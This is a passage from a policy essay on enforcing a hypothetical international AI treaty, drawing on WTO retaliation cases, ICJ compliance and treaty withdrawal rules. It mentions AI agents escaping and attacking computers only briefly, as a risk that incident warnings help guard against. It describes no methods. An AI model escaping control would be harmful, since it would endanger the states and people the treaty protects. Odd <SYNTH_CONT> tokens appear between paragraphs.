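The guarantee is probably worth the most to A, because a state can comply with a narrow order and then do something similar. Japan revoked its whaling permits after the 2014 judgment, but in late 2015 it sent ships back to the Antarctic under a new programme with a smaller quota. If the tribunal ruled only on D's March-to-May run, D could start another run under a different name.

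### How Antigua won the right to retaliate

If the losing state does not comply, the winner may be able to suspend benefits that it owes the loser. WTO law ties the amount to lost trade:

permitted retaliation per year = trade the winner would have had if the loser had complied − trade it actually had

Estimates of the loss from non-compliance depend on what compliance would have looked like. Antigua and Barbuda, which had complained in 2003 about the American ban on online gambling, won a compliance ruling in March 2007 and asked for $3.4 billion a year. The United States put the loss at no more than $0.5 million. USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2007) noted that Antigua's figure was nearly four times the country's economic output.

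In a decision circulated in December 2007, the WTO arbitrators allowed $21 million a year. Antigua had assumed that compliance would open the entire American market for online gambling. Most of the arbitrators assumed that the United States would open only remote betting on horse races, because the ruling against it depended on that point alone.

Restricting American services would mostly have hurt Antiguans, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend its protection of American intellectual property instead, as IP-Watch's *WTO* (2013) explains. In theory, Antigua could have let a website sell American films without paying their owners, up to the annual limit. WTO members gave the final authorisation in January 2013.

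Antigua does not seem to have used that right. IP-Watch (2017) reports that in September 2017 it was still threatening to, and that it told the WTO the United States owed it some $200 million and had offered about $2 million. The award capped Antigua's retaliation at $21 million a year. Mike Palmedo, who runs the website infojustice, describes it as an order to pay that amount, but it created no debt that a court could collect. The US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, still listed the dispute as pending in March 2026.

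The United States also decided to withdraw its promise to open the gambling sector, which the services agreement permits if a member negotiates compensation with those affected (ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* describes the procedure). The European Union, Canada and Japan accepted better access to other American service sectors as compensation, but Antigua, which had brought the original complaint, got no such deal.

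Ecuador had a similar experience with European rules on bananas. It won the right to retaliate, but Hoekman and colleagues judge that retaliating would have been costly for Ecuador and unlikely to make the European Union change its rules. The EU took about twenty years to change them.

### Airbus, Boeing and retaliation between equals

The United States and the European Union could each hurt the other economically. Both filed complaints about aircraft subsidies in October 2004. Fifteen years later, in October 2019, an arbitrator allowed the United States to impose countermeasures on about $7.5 billion of European trade a year. In October 2020, the European Union won permission to do the same to about $4 billion of American trade a year. Each put tariffs on the other's aircraft and on unrelated products, such as European wine and cheese.

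In March 2021 the United States and the European Union paused their tariffs in the Airbus–Boeing dispute, and in June they agreed to suspend them for five years while they discussed limits on subsidies. By then the dispute had lasted 16 years and eight months. The rulings had given both sides a reason to negotiate, though they had not ended the subsidies. Because the US case finished first, the United States also had a year in which only it could retaliate.

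If A were much smaller than B, its position would be closer to Antigua's. But even a large A would gain nothing from the WTO formula, because D's missing notice did not reduce A's trade. An AI treaty needs another measure, such as a percentage of the developer's revenue, and benefits that members would not want to lose.

### Which benefits A could suspend

| Benefit | Pressure on B | Effect on safety |
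|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Strong, if A makes chips that B cannot replace | Slows B's next large run, but encourages chip production that nobody tracks |
| Access to A's models | Moderate, and weaker once open models catch up | B's hospitals and power companies may lose tools for finding security flaws |
| Recognition of B's safety tests | Moderate, if D sells in A | Probably improves it, because A's testers examine D's models again |
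| Shared safety research | Weak | Makes accidents in B more likely |
| Warnings about incidents | Weak | Leaves both states less prepared for an escaped agent |
| A's own duty to send notices | Depends on how much B values them | Leaves both states blind |

The lower half of the table lists the items that two states would find easiest to suspend, because suspending them requires no factory or market. Suspending them also does the most damage to the treaty's purpose. If A stops telling B how to prevent agents from escaping, an agent that escapes from D may attack computers in A. The treaty should therefore exclude safety research and incident warnings from retaliation.

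Cutting off chips would be the strongest sanction, but only if the treaty had first guaranteed a supply of tracked chips to states in good standing. The United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and it could not threaten to withdraw chips it does not supply. Many American officials would object to the guarantee. And if A cut off the supply over every late notice, B would build its own chip factories and lose its main reason to cooperate.

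### Why a state might obey anyway

Most losing states comply. The WTO claims that its members follow rulings in about 90 per cent of cases. Garay and colleagues cite one study that found states fully complied with 80 per cent of the International Court of Justice's final judgments between 1946 and 1987, and 60 per cent from then until 2004. The UN Security Council has never used its power to enforce these judgments, so states must have had other reasons to comply.

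Alexianu suggests that an order can work without a police force because other governments and a state's own citizens can use it as an argument, and because it gives both parties some indication of who is likely to win. Shortly before the hearings on Gaza, Israel's attorney general warned that calls to harm civilians intentionally might be crimes. Alexianu also expected Dutch campaigners to use the order in their lawsuit against exports of aircraft parts to Israel. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered those exports to stop, mainly on the basis of arms export rules, but the Dutch Supreme Court later returned the decision to the government.

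Something similar could happen inside B. A regulator who had wanted to inspect D for months could cite the award if B's ministers hesitated. D's insurers and foreign customers might demand the missing tests. This could work even if B's leaders don't care about international law, as long as independent officials, companies or courts can act on the ruling. If B's government controls all of them, the award has fewer ways to take effect.

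Garay and colleagues would go further and let every state enforce the court's judgments, including through countermeasures, because ignoring the court harms all states that rely on peaceful settlement. They expect critics to object that the UN Charter leaves enforcement to the Security Council, that the result could be chaos, and that powerful states would benefit most. Their proposal is not established law, and it concerns the court's judgments, so it would not automatically cover an award from A and B's arbitrators. A treaty with 60 parties could give them all this right, and B might then face restrictions from every country that sells it chips.

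The high compliance rates are weaker evidence that states would obey rulings on AI than they seem, because states mostly accept a tribunal for disputes they can tolerate losing. China's reaction to the South China Sea award shows what may happen when a great power thinks it cannot tolerate a loss. The cases that most worry Garay and colleagues also concern war and alleged genocide. A should therefore not plan its defence on the assumption that B would give up a model that B's army considered decisive.

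### Leaving the treaty

A state that does not want to disobey a ruling can withdraw from the treaty instead. After the new whaling programme, Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the whaling convention, and it left on 30 June 2019. It ended its Antarctic hunts, as Australia had sought in court, but it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, and the convention no longer bound one of the main whaling states.

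Arms control treaties usually let a party leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and the party decides for itself whether they have. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty three months. If a treaty says nothing about leaving, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The departing party must then give 12 months' notice.

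Ninety days' notice of withdrawal is too short for an AI treaty. If B had given notice of withdrawal on 1 March, when D's run began, it would have left the treaty on 30 May, a day after the run ended, and nothing in the treaty would have required D to test the model before 1 September. A would still have had a claim over the missing notice, because withdrawal does not cancel earlier breaches.

With a year's notice, B would have remained bound until the following March, and D would have had to test the model or hold it back for six months. The treaty could add that its testing rules continue to apply to any model trained while B was a party, and that inspectors may make a final visit before B leaves. B's negotiators would resist both provisions, since a state that fears being trapped may never join. The longer notice period could not physically stop a government that had decided to leave.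 But B would have to choose between waiting and openly breaching the treaty, and A would have up to a year to negotiate or prepare its own defences.
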